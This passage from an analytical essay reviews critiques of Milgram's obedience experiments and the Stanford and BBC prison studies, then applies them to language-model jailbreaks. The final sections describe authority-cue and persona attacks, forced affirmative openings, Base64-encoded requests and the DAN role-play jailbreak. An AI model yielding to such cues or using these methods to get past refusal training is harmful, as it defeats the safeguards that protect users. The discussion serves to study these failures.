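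More recent experiments suggest that the wish to please researchers usually has only a small effect in surveys and online tasks. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told participants which way the researchers expected them to respond. Across 11 standard tasks, the estimated bounds on the resulting distortion averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers intended. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to respond as the researchers expected didn't consistently change them.

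These findings make it less likely that participants' eagerness to help distorts most survey experiments, but they don't settle what happened in Milgram's laboratory. An experimenter's behaviour can show participants both what result he wants and what is really going on. The online studies measured how people respond to the researcher's wishes, while Orne's criticism of Milgram depends mostly on what participants could infer about the danger. Someone who concludes that the shocks are harmless may carry on without any desire to please the experimenter.

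### Quasi-controls and the nitric acid

Orne thought it was futile to try to design an experiment without demand characteristics, because people who know they are in a study will always form some idea of its purpose. He proposed estimating the influence of demand characteristics with what he called quasi-controls. In these, researchers ask people to help them discover what the procedure reveals about the study's purpose, whereas an ordinary control group goes without the treatment so that researchers can see what changes.

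The simplest quasi-control is a careful interview after the experiment. Orne warned that these interviews often end in a "pact of ignorance". Participants who admit that they saw through the deception may find that they have wasted their time, and the researcher would have to discard their results and replace them, so neither has much reason to pursue the subject. People may also become suspicious only at the end of the experiment, or during the interview itself, and then report a suspicion that had no effect on what they did.

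Researchers can also run what Orne called a non-experiment. They show people the room and the equipment, explain the procedure, and ask them to respond as if they had been through it. The psychologist Daryl Bem did something similar in 1967 with experiments on cognitive dissonance, the theory that people adjust their attitudes when these clash with their actions. He described the experiments to people who hadn't taken part, and their answers closely resembled the original results, even though the theory's supporters had said that it made surprising predictions.

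The third method uses simulators, people who pretend to have had a treatment. The experimenter doesn't know who is pretending, and the simulators are aware of this. Orne used this method to study hypnosis and found that simulators could deceive even experienced hypnotists.

None of these methods can prove that demand characteristics caused a result. If simulators behave exactly like hypnotised people, the hypnotised people could have been responding to the same cues, but hypnosis might still have affected them. In such cases, Orne concluded only that the experiment had not demonstrated an effect of hypnosis.

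Orne applied the method to an old dispute about whether a hypnotist can make someone commit a crime. Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, recount a demonstration that the French psychologist Pierre Janet described in 1889. In front of an audience of jurists and doctors, a hypnotised woman stabbed people with rubber daggers and "poisoned" their tea with sugar. After the guests had left, some students told her she was alone and should undress for a bath, and she woke immediately, greatly disturbed.

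Later experiments seemed more convincing. In 1939, Rowland reported that hypnotised people would throw fuming nitric acid at a research assistant. They were horrified when he asked them in their normal state whether they would do such a thing. In 1965, Orne and Frederick Evans repeated the experiment, but added a group who only pretended to be hypnotised. Five of the six hypnotised people threw the acid, and so did all six who were pretending. The participants also put a snake they knew was poisonous into a bag, and took a coin out of the acid with their bare fingers.

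Rowland had asked people whether they would throw acid at somebody, whereas Orne and Evans told people to do it. Orne and Holland think this explains why people who weren't hypnotised refused in the first case and obeyed in the second. Asking the question leaves the danger obvious, but an experimenter who clearly intends someone to throw the acid also implies that it must be safe. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had no doubt at all that the researchers had taken every care to protect them from serious harm, which the researchers had. Orne's colleagues, who weren't participants in the study, refused to try any of these acts.

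### The calm experimenter

Orne and Holland thought that Milgram's participants, too, had good reason to conclude that nobody was in danger. The experimenter had told them that this was a fairly simple study of punishment and memory. He then sat calmly while a man in the next room pounded on the wall or demanded to be let out. Milgram saw this as the behaviour of a legitimate authority. Orne and Holland argued that it could equally well have reassured participants, since a responsible scientist wouldn't ignore a real emergency for the sake of a memory test.

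They compare the experiment to a magic trick in which one member of the audience lies in a guillotine and another has to release the blade. The magician first chops a cabbage in half to show that the guillotine works. The second volunteer may laugh nervously, but will still pull the lever, knowing that no one will be hurt.

It also wasn't clear from the cover story why the experimenter needed a volunteer to read out the words and press the switches, since he could easily have done both himself. Orne and Holland thought some participants would realise that he was studying them, not the learner.

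The two critics also proposed an explanation for why obedience fell as the learner came closer, one of Milgram's best-known findings. When the learner was in another room, they argued, participants had little evidence of his suffering, and the experimenter's calm suggested he was safe. On this view, a good actor in the same room made the danger more believable, so more people refused. Milgram had thought they refused because it was harder to hurt someone nearby.

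This explanation could also account for the results of several other versions of the experiment. When the experimenter left the room, participants could no longer see that he was calm. When two experimenters disagreed, at least one of them seemed to think that something was wrong. Participants who could choose the voltage had no instruction to suggest that a severe shock would be safe, which may be why almost nobody went to the end. But the version with the highest obedience is harder to explain. When somebody else pressed the switches, nearly all the participants carried on, although they had no better reason to think the learner was unharmed. They may have felt less responsible.

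Orne and Holland's weakest argument is about some versions of the experiment in which many people obeyed even though the learner mentioned a heart condition and complained about it during the shocks. They say it is difficult to imagine anybody continuing under these circumstances, so the participants can't have believed it. But Milgram was trying to find out whether people would continue. If high obedience counts as proof of disbelief, no result could show that people will obey a harmful order.

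Predictions raise a similar difficulty. Orne wrote that researchers can be more confident in a result if people who only hear about the experiment fail to predict it. Milgram's result looks strong by that standard, since the Yale students had expected almost nobody to go to 450 volts, but they hadn't met the experimenter or seen how calm he was. Orne's colleagues also expected few people to pick up the snake or touch the acid, and they were wrong, perhaps for the same reason. A proper non-experiment would have shown the students everything the participants saw.

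Holland tested some of these ideas in his 1967 doctoral research, using a procedure modelled on Milgram's. In early trials without sounds of distress, participants said afterwards that they had been certain the learner had escaped or been released. Holland then added moans and groans and took great care over the deception. Even so, when he questioned participants closely, three-quarters said they hadn't really believed it.

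Holland also had two other groups. He told one that there would be something "fishy" about the experiment and that they should act as if they hadn't noticed. He told the other that the shocks were only a tenth as strong as labeled. Neither group's obedience differed significantly from that of people who had received no warning. Both groups seemed anxious and torn about what to do, and an experimenter who didn't know which group each person was in couldn't tell them apart.

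This is strong evidence that we can't tell from watching participants what they believed. People who knew something was wrong with the set-up still looked distressed, and some later said they thought the situation called for it. The comparison can't show whether belief affects obedience, though, because most people in the group that wasn't warned didn't believe the shocks were real either.

Orne and Holland doubted that an experiment could show how people obey elsewhere, even if its participants were convinced. They suggested asking a secretary to type a letter, check it for errors, tear it up and type it again. They predicted that the secretary would quit after two or three rounds, although the same person would probably keep going in an experiment. They concluded that to study obedience properly, researchers would need experiments that participants didn't recognise as experiments.

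The nurses in Hofling's 1966 study didn't know they were in a study, so they can't have been trying to help a psychologist, but nearly all of them still obeyed a doctor's order. High obedience therefore doesn't require a laboratory, although the nurses may have trusted the doctor much as Orne's volunteers trusted Orne.

### Does it matter whether they were sure?

Milgram replied that most of his participants had believed him, since 80.1% later said they had thought the shocks were fully or probably real. This seems nearly the opposite of Holland's result, but part of the gap may come from the questions. A person who thought the learner was "probably" getting shocks counts as a believer in Milgram's figure, but might also have told Holland that he didn't *really* believe it. Milgram's participants also had a reason to hide their doubts if they thought admitting them would spoil his data. But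 people may also report more suspicion than they had at the time if an interviewer presses them for it.

Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, accepts that some participants, and perhaps many, suspected a trick. He argues that the experiments are valid anyway, because they only had to make people uncertain. Participants couldn't see through the wall, so they could never be sure that the learner was unharmed. Anyone who carried on risked seriously injuring another person, and could have avoided that risk completely by stopping.

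Some participants reasoned this way themselves. In the version where the learner was a friend or relative, one man said he didn't believe the shocks were real. The experimenter replied that in that case he might as well continue, but the man refused, saying, "I can't take that chance".

Russell also describes how Milgram managed this uncertainty. In a pilot study, participants could neither see nor hear the learner, and nearly all of them went to the end. If everybody had obeyed in the first experiment, Milgram would have had nothing to compare later versions with, so he had the learner pound on the wall. He wanted the procedure to be convincing, but he also wanted high obedience, which was more likely if participants could tell themselves that the learner might be fine.

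Russell's argument preserves an important part of the experiments' value, because even a doubtful participant was deciding whether to risk somebody else's safety. But Russell goes too far in saying that this nullifies Orne and Holland's criticism. How bad it is to take a risk depends on how large the risk seems. People board aeroplanes without examining the pilot and swallow pills without analysing them, as Orne and Holland point out, and nobody thinks this is reckless. A participant who thought there was an even chance that the learner was in agony did something terrible by continuing, but one who put the chance at one in a thousand, trusting Yale not to allow it, may have been no more reckless than an airline passenger. Researchers still need to know what participants believed to work out how many were in each position.

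On this reading, the experiments measured how far people will rely on an authority's implied assurance that something is safe when they can't check it, rather than whether they will knowingly hurt someone because of an order. This is still relevant to authority cues in jailbreaks, because a model can't check those either.

Other philosophers and psychologists reject the idea that disbelief explains the results. In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue that disbelief can't easily account for how people behaved in Milgram's experiments and the many replications, and that it doesn't fit well with what participants said about their experience.

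Experiments with real shocks give some support to their view. Caspar (2021) reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of about 800 volunteers she had tested disobeyed her orders, 21 of them out of concern for others. She and her colleagues had used real shocks, so people evidently don't need to think the pain is fake to obey. But if the shocks were like those in her later experiment with Le, they were mildly painful and the recipients had agreed to them in advance, so her volunteers could reasonably trust that nobody would come to lasting harm. Giving such a shock is different from giving one that you think may kill a man with a weak heart.

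Russell found an undated note in Milgram's papers in which Milgram imagined offering volunteers about $100 to risk real shocks of up to 450 volts, after telling them exactly what the experiment involved. Milgram guessed that this would make little or no difference to the results, but no such experiment has been run to test his guess.

People can be upset by a scene they know is fake, so the distress of Milgram's participants, which some of his defenders point to, doesn't show that the deception worked. Russell quotes a 1977 argument by Patten that if participants had calmly followed instructions, we would have good grounds for thinking that the deception had failed. That may be so, but Holland's forewarned participants seemed distressed too. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006), participants gave shocks to a computer-generated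 woman who protested and asked to stop. All of them knew that she wasn't real, but those who could see and hear her still tended to react, in their behaviour and their bodies, as if she were.

### What the archives add

Since Milgram's papers and tapes became available in the 1990s, several researchers have looked for better evidence of what participants believed. They have also found that participants didn't all receive the same information.

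Russell describes one session in which the experimenter left the room, supposedly to ask the learner whether he was willing to go on. This might have reassured the participant far more than any of the standard prods. In another session, late in the research, the experimenter pressed a woman 26 times to continue. Differences like these make it hard to say what cues a typical participant had. Russell argues that the result can't depend on one experimenter's improvisation, because other researchers have repeated the basic experiment and usually found similarly high obedience. But the replications don't settle what participants believed, because a procedure that reliably makes people suspicious would also give similar results each time.

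Milgram also misled people after the sessions because he worried that word would spread around New Haven that the shocks were fake. According to Russell, about 600 participants left the laboratory thinking that they had given real shocks. The staff apparently told most of them that the machine's labels referred to its effects on mice and small rats, so the learner hadn't been in as much pain as he seemed to be. One man seems to have taken the danger seriously, since he later searched a newspaper's death notices to see if he had helped to kill the learner.

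Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, produced the most direct evidence on whether belief affected obedience, in an analysis that Milgram never published. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) found it in the archive and reported it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. Murata had divided the participants in each version of the experiment into those who fully believed they were causing pain and those who didn't. In 18 of the 23 versions, the full believers gave lower shocks on average.

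If belief made no difference, the full believers should have given lower shocks in about half of the versions. The chance of this happening in 18 or more of the 23 would be roughly one in 190, so belief and obedience were probably linked. Perry and colleagues conclude that people who thought they were causing pain were more likely to defy the experimenter, and that scepticism inflated obedience.

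Participants' behavior may also have influenced the beliefs they reported, since they reported them after they had obeyed or refused. Somebody who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to decide he had never really believed the shocks were real, while somebody who had refused could take credit for saving a man from danger. Both motives would produce the pattern Murata found, even if the two groups had been equally convinced during the experiment. The comparison also combines people who thought the shocks were probably real with people who were sure they were fake, so it can't show how much each of these groups contributed to the difference.

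The interviews that Hollander and Turowetz studied have the advantage of having taken place immediately after the sessions. Jarrett (2017) reports that 72% of the 46 obedient participants said at some point that they hadn't thought the learner was really being harmed. Russell quotes one obedient participant who figured the researchers wouldn't get themselves into trouble by seriously injuring anybody. Orne and Holland had proposed almost exactly this reasoning.

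In PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), Perry says that obedience depended on participants' common-sense judgements about whether the scenario was real. The interviews make this plausible for many participants. But they were talking to someone connected with the experiment, minutes after doing something they might have found shameful. Interviewing them so soon reduced the problem of memory, but a participant who wanted an excuse might have said "I knew he was all right" even if he hadn't believed it during the experiment.

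Recordings of the sessions avoid this problem because they capture what people did before anyone asked them to explain it. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 complete sessions from four versions of the experiment similar to Milgram's standard one. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes their findings, which appeared in *Political Psychology*.

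For each shock, participants were supposed to read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and then read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy checked whether participants completed all five steps properly in each sequence. Obedient participants always pressed the switch, but none followed the whole procedure throughout the session. On average, they broke it in 48.4% of their sequences. Participants who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of their sequences before stopping, and several never broke it before they quit.

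The most common violation in the obedient sessions was reading out the next question while the learner was screaming. The learner couldn't have heard it, so he was bound to get it wrong and receive another shock, which made the exercise useless for studying memory. The experimenter seldom corrected anybody, and Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that his silence helped turn an orderly experiment into unauthorised violence in which participants felt trapped.

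These findings don't fit well with the idea that obedient participants were devoted to the memory study. Orne's volunteers added digits quickly and accurately for hours, even when they had to tear up the results, whereas Milgram's most obedient participants did much of their work badly. However, the findings don't rule out demand characteristics. A participant who had guessed that the study was really about his willingness to press the switch, or who thought the screams came from an actor, would have had no reason to care about the word pairs.

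The difference between 48.4% and 30.6% may also partly reflect how long each group stayed in the session. Participants in both groups rarely broke the rules early on, when the learner was fairly quiet. Violations increased sharply once he began to protest more, and in the obedient sessions they stayed common after he fell silent. People who refused had left by then, so their average includes fewer of the most difficult sequences. To find out whether obedient participants were really more careless, we would need to compare the two groups at the same voltages.

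Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge that recordings can't directly reveal motives. A man who talks over the screams might be panicking and trying to get it over with, shutting out a sound he can't bear, or bored by a performance he has seen through, and all three would sound much the same on tape.

Kaposi gives an example on a page published by The Open University. Late in one session, a participant reads out a question and gets only silence. The participant asks whether the learner is all right, and the experimenter answers, "Please continue". After a pause, the participant announces 420 volts and gives the shock. Kaposi sees the experimenter's refusal to respond as a form of violence. Orne and Holland would probably have taken it as reassurance, since a scientist who really had an unconscious man in the next room would surely have gone to look. The participant was worried enough to ask, which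 suggests some doubt about the learner's safety, but it isn't clear from the tape how much of that doubt remained when the participant gave the shock.

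## Assigned roles in prison simulations and role-played experiments

Milgram's participants also had a role, that of teacher, but explanations of their behavior usually focus on the experimenter who told them to continue. The best-known attempt to show how a role affects people without such an authority present is the Stanford prison experiment of August 1971, in which college students spent six days as guards and prisoners. Its critics say that an authority figure directed participants there too.

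### Six days in a basement

Haney, Banks and Zimbardo (1973), in *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*, wanted to challenge the idea that prisons are brutal because of the kind of people who live and work in them. In a real prison, nobody can separate the effect of the place from the character of its guards and inmates. They therefore built a mock prison in a corridor under Stanford's psychology department and filled it with ordinary students. They advertised for men to take part in a study of "prison life" at $15 a day. From 75 applicants, they chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. Ten prisoners and eleven guards took part in the end.

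Police officers arrested the prisoners at home without warning and took their fingerprints. At the mock prison, the prisoners had to strip and put on a numbered smock, a stocking cap and an ankle chain. The guards got khaki uniforms, mirrored sunglasses and wooden batons. They worked eight-hour shifts and then went home, while the prisoners stayed day and night. Philip Zimbardo acted as superintendent, and an undergraduate assistant, David Jaffe, acted as warden. They forbade physical violence but, according to the 1973 report, otherwise deliberately gave the guards only minimal guidelines, because they wanted to see genuine reactions rather than an ability to follow instructions.

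After the first day, the guards treated meals, sleep and trips to the toilet as privileges that prisoners had to earn. Head counts had taken ten minutes at first, but some later lasted several hours. In the 25 incidents the researchers analysed on video, 61 of the 67 insults were from guards to prisoners, and one person helped another only once. Five prisoners left early, four of them after reactions such as crying, rage and acute anxiety. The researchers had planned to run the prison for up to two weeks but stopped after six days.

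They concluded that the prison situation was "a sufficient condition to produce aberrant, anti-social behavior". This could mean that the guards didn't need unusual personalities to behave badly. The personality tests give this first reading some support, since everyone scored in the normal range and the two groups hardly differed. But it could also mean that making someone a guard is enough to make him cruel, which is how many people remember the study. A 2012 textbook that Zimbardo co-wrote came close to this second reading, claiming that merely putting on the uniforms had transformed the participants.

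The results contradict this stronger claim. The researchers judged that at least a third of the guards had become far more aggressive than one would expect in a simulation. Others were tough but kept to the rules, and a few hardly used their power. The design also could not isolate the effect of the role, because every guard had the uniform, the briefing, the other guards and Zimbardo as superintendent, and the only comparison group was the prisoners. A test of the role alone would have needed some guards who had only the title.

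The prisoners' distress is even weaker evidence about roles, because someone who is short of sleep, locked in a small room and regularly insulted can become miserable without identifying with the role of prisoner.

### Were the guards acting?

Haney and colleagues expected readers to object that everyone was playing a part, and they accepted that demand characteristics had some influence. They therefore looked at what participants did when they thought nobody was watching. About 90% of the prisoners' private conversations were about the prison. Guards often harassed prisoners more when alone with them, for example on the way to the toilet. One guard kept a prisoner in solitary confinement all night and tried to hide this from the experimenters, whom the guards considered too soft.

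The prisoners' conversations don't show much, because hungry men would probably talk about food and escape whether or not they felt like prisoners. The guards' harassment out of camera range is better evidence, because a guard who was cruel only to please the experimenters had no reason to hide his cruelty from them. However, the researchers learned about this harassment from data they gathered afterwards, and they don't report how often it happened.

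In 1975, the psychologists Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi described the Stanford set-up to college students and asked what the researchers expected to happen, a method close to Orne's "non-experiment". About four in five students worked out the hypothesis, and about nine in ten predicted that the guards would be hostile or oppressive. Banuazizi and Movahedi argued that the Stanford participants had probably drawn on the same stereotypes of guards and prisoners.

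By this test, the prison experiment does worse than Milgram's, because Yale students failed to predict Milgram's result. But a correct prediction doesn't prove that the guards were acting on the same expectation. The students who predicted hostility may have understood what happens when some people have power over others.

When the researchers asked the guards why they had continued as prisoners broke down in front of them, most said they were "just playing the role" of a tough guard. None of the guards had doubted that the distress was real. Haney and colleagues regard this answer as a way of avoiding responsibility, but it may also have been accurate, since a guard could be playing a role while really keeping a prisoner awake.

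### What the experimenters told the guards

For decades, the main public evidence of the guards' instructions was a short passage from Zimbardo's briefing, which he included in a 1992 film. In that passage, he told the guards that they could create boredom, some fear and a sense that the prisoners' lives were totally under "our" control. The French researcher Thibault Le Texier later searched the study's archive at Stanford and published what he found in a 2018 book and a 2019 article, *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*. *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, 2019) sets out his main findings. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher also explain Milgram's results as engaged followership.

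After Zimbardo's briefing, the guards spent another five or six hours with Jaffe. In the part that survives on tape, he told them to give prisoners orders, never requests. When a guard worried that "some of these sadisms" might cause serious problems, Jaffe replied that the team could quickly get prisoners to a health centre. Of the prison's 17 rules, 11 were copied from ones Jaffe had drawn up for an earlier mock prison and most of the others were adapted from them, although Haney and colleagues had written that the guards and the warden developed the rules together.

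The coaching continued during the study. One guard reported that Zimbardo or Jaffe had told him to take a hard line on Wednesday because the guards had been lenient on Tuesday. Another credited Jaffe with "sado-creative ideas", such as blowing whistles outside the cells at night. A third said he kept increasing the harassment partly because Zimbardo saw it and didn't stop him.

Guards who had behaved badly had an obvious reason to blame their superiors afterwards. That motive doesn't affect the recordings, or the testimony of a recruit who withdrew before the study began. He wrote that the orientation had convinced him there would be too much harassment. His departure left the group with one fewer person likely to object.

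In 2019, the psychologist Jared Bartels showed new participants Zimbardo's script for briefing the guards. According to *Rethinking the infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, a Scientific American article by Van Bavel and other critics of the study, the participants expected Zimbardo to be hostile and oppressive and assumed that he expected the same of them as guards. This makes it hard to argue that the briefing was neutral, but Bartels measured what people thought they should do, and some of them might not have done it.

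### The guard who wouldn't be tough

The most detailed recording in the archive is of a meeting early in the study between Jaffe and a man whom Haslam and colleagues call Guard 7. Jaffe had noticed that the guard wasn't joining in. The guard said that he wasn't very tough and that, left to himself, he would let things cool off. Jaffe answered that every guard had to be tough because the experiment would fail if the guards failed in their role.

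He gave reasons as well as instructions. He said the study would expose what prisons do to people and perhaps lead to reform, but the researchers could show the world what happens when guards behave harshly only if their guards did so. He also presented himself and the guard as members of one team. Haslam and colleagues counted 57 uses of "we", "us" or "our", about one every 30 words. In an earlier study, winning candidates in Australian elections used such words about once every 79 words.

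The three researchers call this identity leadership, in which a leader persuades people to do something by presenting it as what "we" do for a cause "we" share. Jaffe was clearly trying to do this, so the original claim that the guards invented their behaviour without guidance is wrong. It is less clear how well the technique worked. In the full recording it failed, because Guard 7 kept objecting and didn't become cruel. But he later recalled that knowing what the experimenters wanted had made it harder for him to challenge crueller guards, which suggests that such pressure can keep people quiet even when it doesn't persuade them.

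Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that a small study without experimental controls can't show that leadership caused the cruelty. The guards might have behaved the same way without any coaching.

Zimbardo and Haney rejected the criticism. When the recordings attracted press attention in 2018, Zimbardo argued that Jaffe had only asked a passive guard to do his job more firmly, and that nobody had given the guards detailed instructions on how to do theirs. In their 2020 reply, *Continuing to Acknowledge the Power of Dehumanizing Environments*, they maintained that the study's main lesson about dehumanizing environments still stood. Reicher, Van Bavel and Haslam (2020) continued the exchange in *Breaking open the jail gates*.

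The reply has some merit, since the guards did improvise, as critics accept, and there is no known instruction to hide a prisoner in solitary confinement from the experimenters. But the 1973 report presented the study as an advance on Milgram's because it had removed the dominant authority figure. If the "environment" includes a superintendent who approves of harshness and a warden who asks for more of it, the study had not removed that figure. It then shows that some ordinary young men will mistreat others when their superiors encourage it, which is worth knowing but close to what Milgram had already reported.

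### Who answers the advertisement

In *Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2007), Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland questioned whether the young men in the original experiment were ordinary. They ran two advertisements for volunteers, one that closely followed the original and mentioned "prison life" and one that left those words out. The people who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism and social dominance, among other traits, and lower on empathy and altruism.

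Random assignment doesn't remove the problem of self-selection. It makes the guards similar to the prisoners, but both groups may still differ from people who saw the advertisement and didn't volunteer. Zimbardo and Haney could point to their volunteers' normal test scores, but their tests had no scales for aggressiveness or narcissism. Carnahan and McFarland studied people who volunteered more than thirty years later, and they didn't put anyone in a simulated prison. They made it plausible that self-selection contributed to the cruelty but couldn't show how much.

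### The BBC prison study

*Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (Reicher and Haslam, 2006) describes a mock prison run in December 2001 in which the researchers did not coach the guards. The BBC built the set in a film studio to the researchers' specifications and broadcast four documentaries about the study. The researchers chose 15 well-adjusted men from 332 applicants and divided them into five guards and ten prisoners, one of whom joined later. The partly random assignment matched the groups on authoritarianism, racism and support for social hierarchy.

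The guards had plenty of power. They had the keys to the cells, a surveillance station, better food and beds, and permission to put prisoners in isolation or on bread and water. The researchers told them to keep the institution running smoothly and had them draw up rules and punishments. The researchers banned violence and guaranteed the prisoners some basic rights, but gave the guards no other guidance on how to run the institution.

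Several guards were uneasy about using their authority, and the group never agreed on how strict to be. Reicher and Haslam had predicted that the guards would identify with their privileged group and impose its power. On the fourth day, a prisoner threw his plate to the ground and demanded better food while his cellmates made demands of their own. Some guards wanted to punish them and others to compromise, until one guard ended the argument by giving a prisoner a cigarette. Two days later, prisoners broke out of their cell and occupied the guards' quarters, which ended the regime.

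The researchers' own prediction failed, which makes it less likely that the guards were following cues about what the researchers wanted. However, the questionnaires support only part of the account. The prisoners' identification with their group rose significantly over the week. The guards' identification fell, but with only five guards, a fall of that size could easily have happened by chance.

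Most of the participants then chose to continue as a commune of equals, which began to fail within about a day. One former guard and three former prisoners planned a new and much harsher prison with themselves in charge, and the commune's supporters put up little resistance. Most of the men who wanted to be brutal guards had therefore been assigned to be prisoners. Reicher and Haslam conclude that tyranny becomes attractive when groups fail, but their evidence comes from one run with one group.

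The BBC study was not intended as an exact replication of the Stanford experiment. The researchers told everyone at the start that a prisoner could be promoted to guard, then ruled this out on the third day to see whether the prisoners would unite. They also brought in an experienced trade union official as a new prisoner. The participants varied in age and class, the prisoners outnumbered the guards by about two to one, and the researchers had screened out people with antisocial tendencies. An independent ethics committee could stop the study at any time.

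The participants also knew that they might appear on national television, and Zimbardo has criticised the study on this ground. A guard who expects his family to watch has a reason to be gentle, however powerful the role is. For all these reasons, we can't learn from the study why the Stanford guards were cruel. It does show that men can have a guard's title, uniform and powers for several days without becoming cruel, which shouldn't happen if the role alone is enough to make them so.

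### Acting out Milgram's experiment

Everyone in the two mock prisons knew that the prison was pretend, but some of what happened there was real. In other studies, people acted out Milgram's experiment knowing that there were no shocks, so almost nothing about the situation was real. The researchers hoped role-playing could replace deception, which many psychologists considered unethical.

Don Mixon described a role-played version of Milgram's obedience experiment in *Instead of Deception* (1972). He had people act out the scene step by step as if it were happening, which he distinguished from asking them to predict what they would do. He also varied the script. When it left unclear whether the learner was in danger, as Milgram's procedure had, some people obeyed and some refused. Obedience fell sharply when the script made clear that the safeguards had failed and the learner was being seriously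 hurt. When it was clear that nobody would be harmed, people continued to obey.

In *Involvement in Role-Playing Simulations* (1978), Daniel Geller had people role-play several versions of Milgram's obedience experiment. Their obedience broadly resembled that of Milgram's participants. Geller was also interested in how absorbed they became in their roles.

Psychologists disagreed about how to interpret such results. Jonathan Freedman had argued in 1969 that role-playing collects people's guesses about how they would behave, and that guesses can't replace observations because the most interesting experiments have results people don't expect. This objection is strong against studies that only ask for predictions, but weaker against Mixon's and Geller's. The Yale students who only made predictions had been far off, so acting out the scene evidently gave people something they didn't get from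 hearing about it.

Mixon, like Orne and Holland, thought the experimenter's reassuring calm was the missing part of the explanation, and the results of his variations on the script fit this view. But the role-players could also have matched Milgram's results because they had heard of them, since the experiment was famous by the 1970s. Or they may have pressed the switches because nothing was at stake for them, since a person who wouldn't risk hurting a stranger can still play someone who would.

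Role-players and deceived participants may therefore behave alike for different reasons. When the two groups match, we can't tell just from the number of people who go to 450 volts whether they thought the danger was real. The same was true of Holland's forewarned participants.

Whether acting a part reveals anything about real conduct also depends on the act's effects. Pressing a dead switch in a play harms nobody and few people would refuse to do it, so it isn't situational compliance. The Stanford guards actually deprived people of sleep, even if they told themselves they were playing a role. A model that writes dangerous instructions in the voice of a fictional chemist is more like the guards in this respect, because the instructions work equally well outside the story.

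### A role, instructions, a cause and an audience

The most useful evidence on what a role adds comes from a less famous mock prison. Haslam and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams told different groups of guards to run their prison in an authoritarian, democratic or participatory way. Only the authoritarian instructions led to hostility like that at Stanford. Guards taught to respect prisoners as individuals and include them in decisions were much less aggressive. The study varied the instructions while keeping the role the same, but the instructions came with training, so it doesn't separate the effect of a sentence of guidance from that of a whole style of management.

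Together with the BBC study, this suggests that assigning people a role does little to make them cruel unless they also learn from a briefing, stereotypes or colleagues that the role calls for cruelty. At Stanford, the most hostile guards on each shift took the lead, and the gentler ones never contradicted them. A role alone still has milder effects. The BBC guards remained willing to do extra work to keep the prison running, while the prisoners became less willing as the week went on.

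The evidence that a noble purpose affects how people behave in a role is weaker. One Stanford guard wrote that he had acted "guard-like" because he thought the experiment was important, but Jaffe's long appeal to prison reform didn't persuade Guard 7. No prison study has compared guards given a noble purpose with guards given none. Obedience experiments have made a similar comparison by presenting the same task as more or less scientific, with mixed results.

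Nobody has varied the audience in a mock prison either. An audience probably restrains or encourages people depending on what they think it wants to see. Zimbardo's presence seems to have encouraged the guard who noticed that Zimbardo never intervened, but the guard who hid his prisoner overnight thought the experimenters would disapprove. The BBC's cameras may have made everyone behave better.

If language models resembled people in this respect, a persona prompt that only named a character would do little to make a model break its rules, while one that also described the character as someone who never refuses would do more.

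## How training could produce compliance without social pressure

Suppose the model in the detective-novel case refuses a stranger who asks for the murderer's name, but gives it to someone who says she is the novel's editor. A person who did this might be afraid of offending the editor. There are at least five ways training could produce the same difference in a model without any such fear.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, found that compliance differed between requests from a stranger and requests from a famous expert. In their example, both prompts told the model that it was a chemistry student and set the request in an imagined encounter, so only the authority cue varied. This is a fair test of the cue within a role-play, but it can't show whether an ordinary user who claims to be an expert would have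 the same effect, or why the cue worked.

### Competing objectives and gaps in refusal training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argued that safety training fails in two ways, one of which is that its objectives compete. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One of the paper's attacks added an instruction to begin the reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model produced the phrase. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in ordinary text, so the model went on to answer the harmful request. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers.

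Refusal training also has gaps. It uses far less text than pre-training, and the text is less varied, so a model may understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of representing data as strings of characters. Models that refused a request in English would decode and answer the same request in Base64. The encoding adds no social pressure, such as an order from a superior, so this kind of failure can happen without it.

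Either failure could explain why the editor succeeds. Her professional reason may strengthen the case for helping. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives this explanation for prompts that mention research or education. Or the refusal training may have included requests from curious readers but none from editors. A developer could close that gap by adding examples of people falsely claiming to be editors. Wei and colleagues thought that objectives would still compete in bigger models, because the conflict comes from what developers train for.

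These objectives competed during training, and only the probabilities that training produced remain in the conversation. The explanation doesn't require the model to feel torn, as one of Milgram's participants might between the experimenter and the learner, or to find it unpleasant to refuse an editor.

Wei and colleagues also applied their explanation to DAN, a role-play jailbreak widely shared at the time. They pointed to its dense instructions on how to play the character and to the label it required at the start of replies. If they are right, much of the compliance that people credited to the character came from orders about the output. Testing this would require giving a model the same orders without the character.

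### Deference learned from human text

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they think the most plausible explanation starts with the training text, where people repeatedly defer to experts, return favours and keep commitments. A model that learns to predict this text learns these patterns too. Human raters then reinforce the patterns by rewarding replies that seem polite and cooperative. The researchers call the resulting behaviour "parahuman".

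On this account, the model gives the editor the name because editors in human writing usually get what they ask for. The model could comply for this reason even if, unlike the bookshop clerk, it had nothing to lose by refusing.

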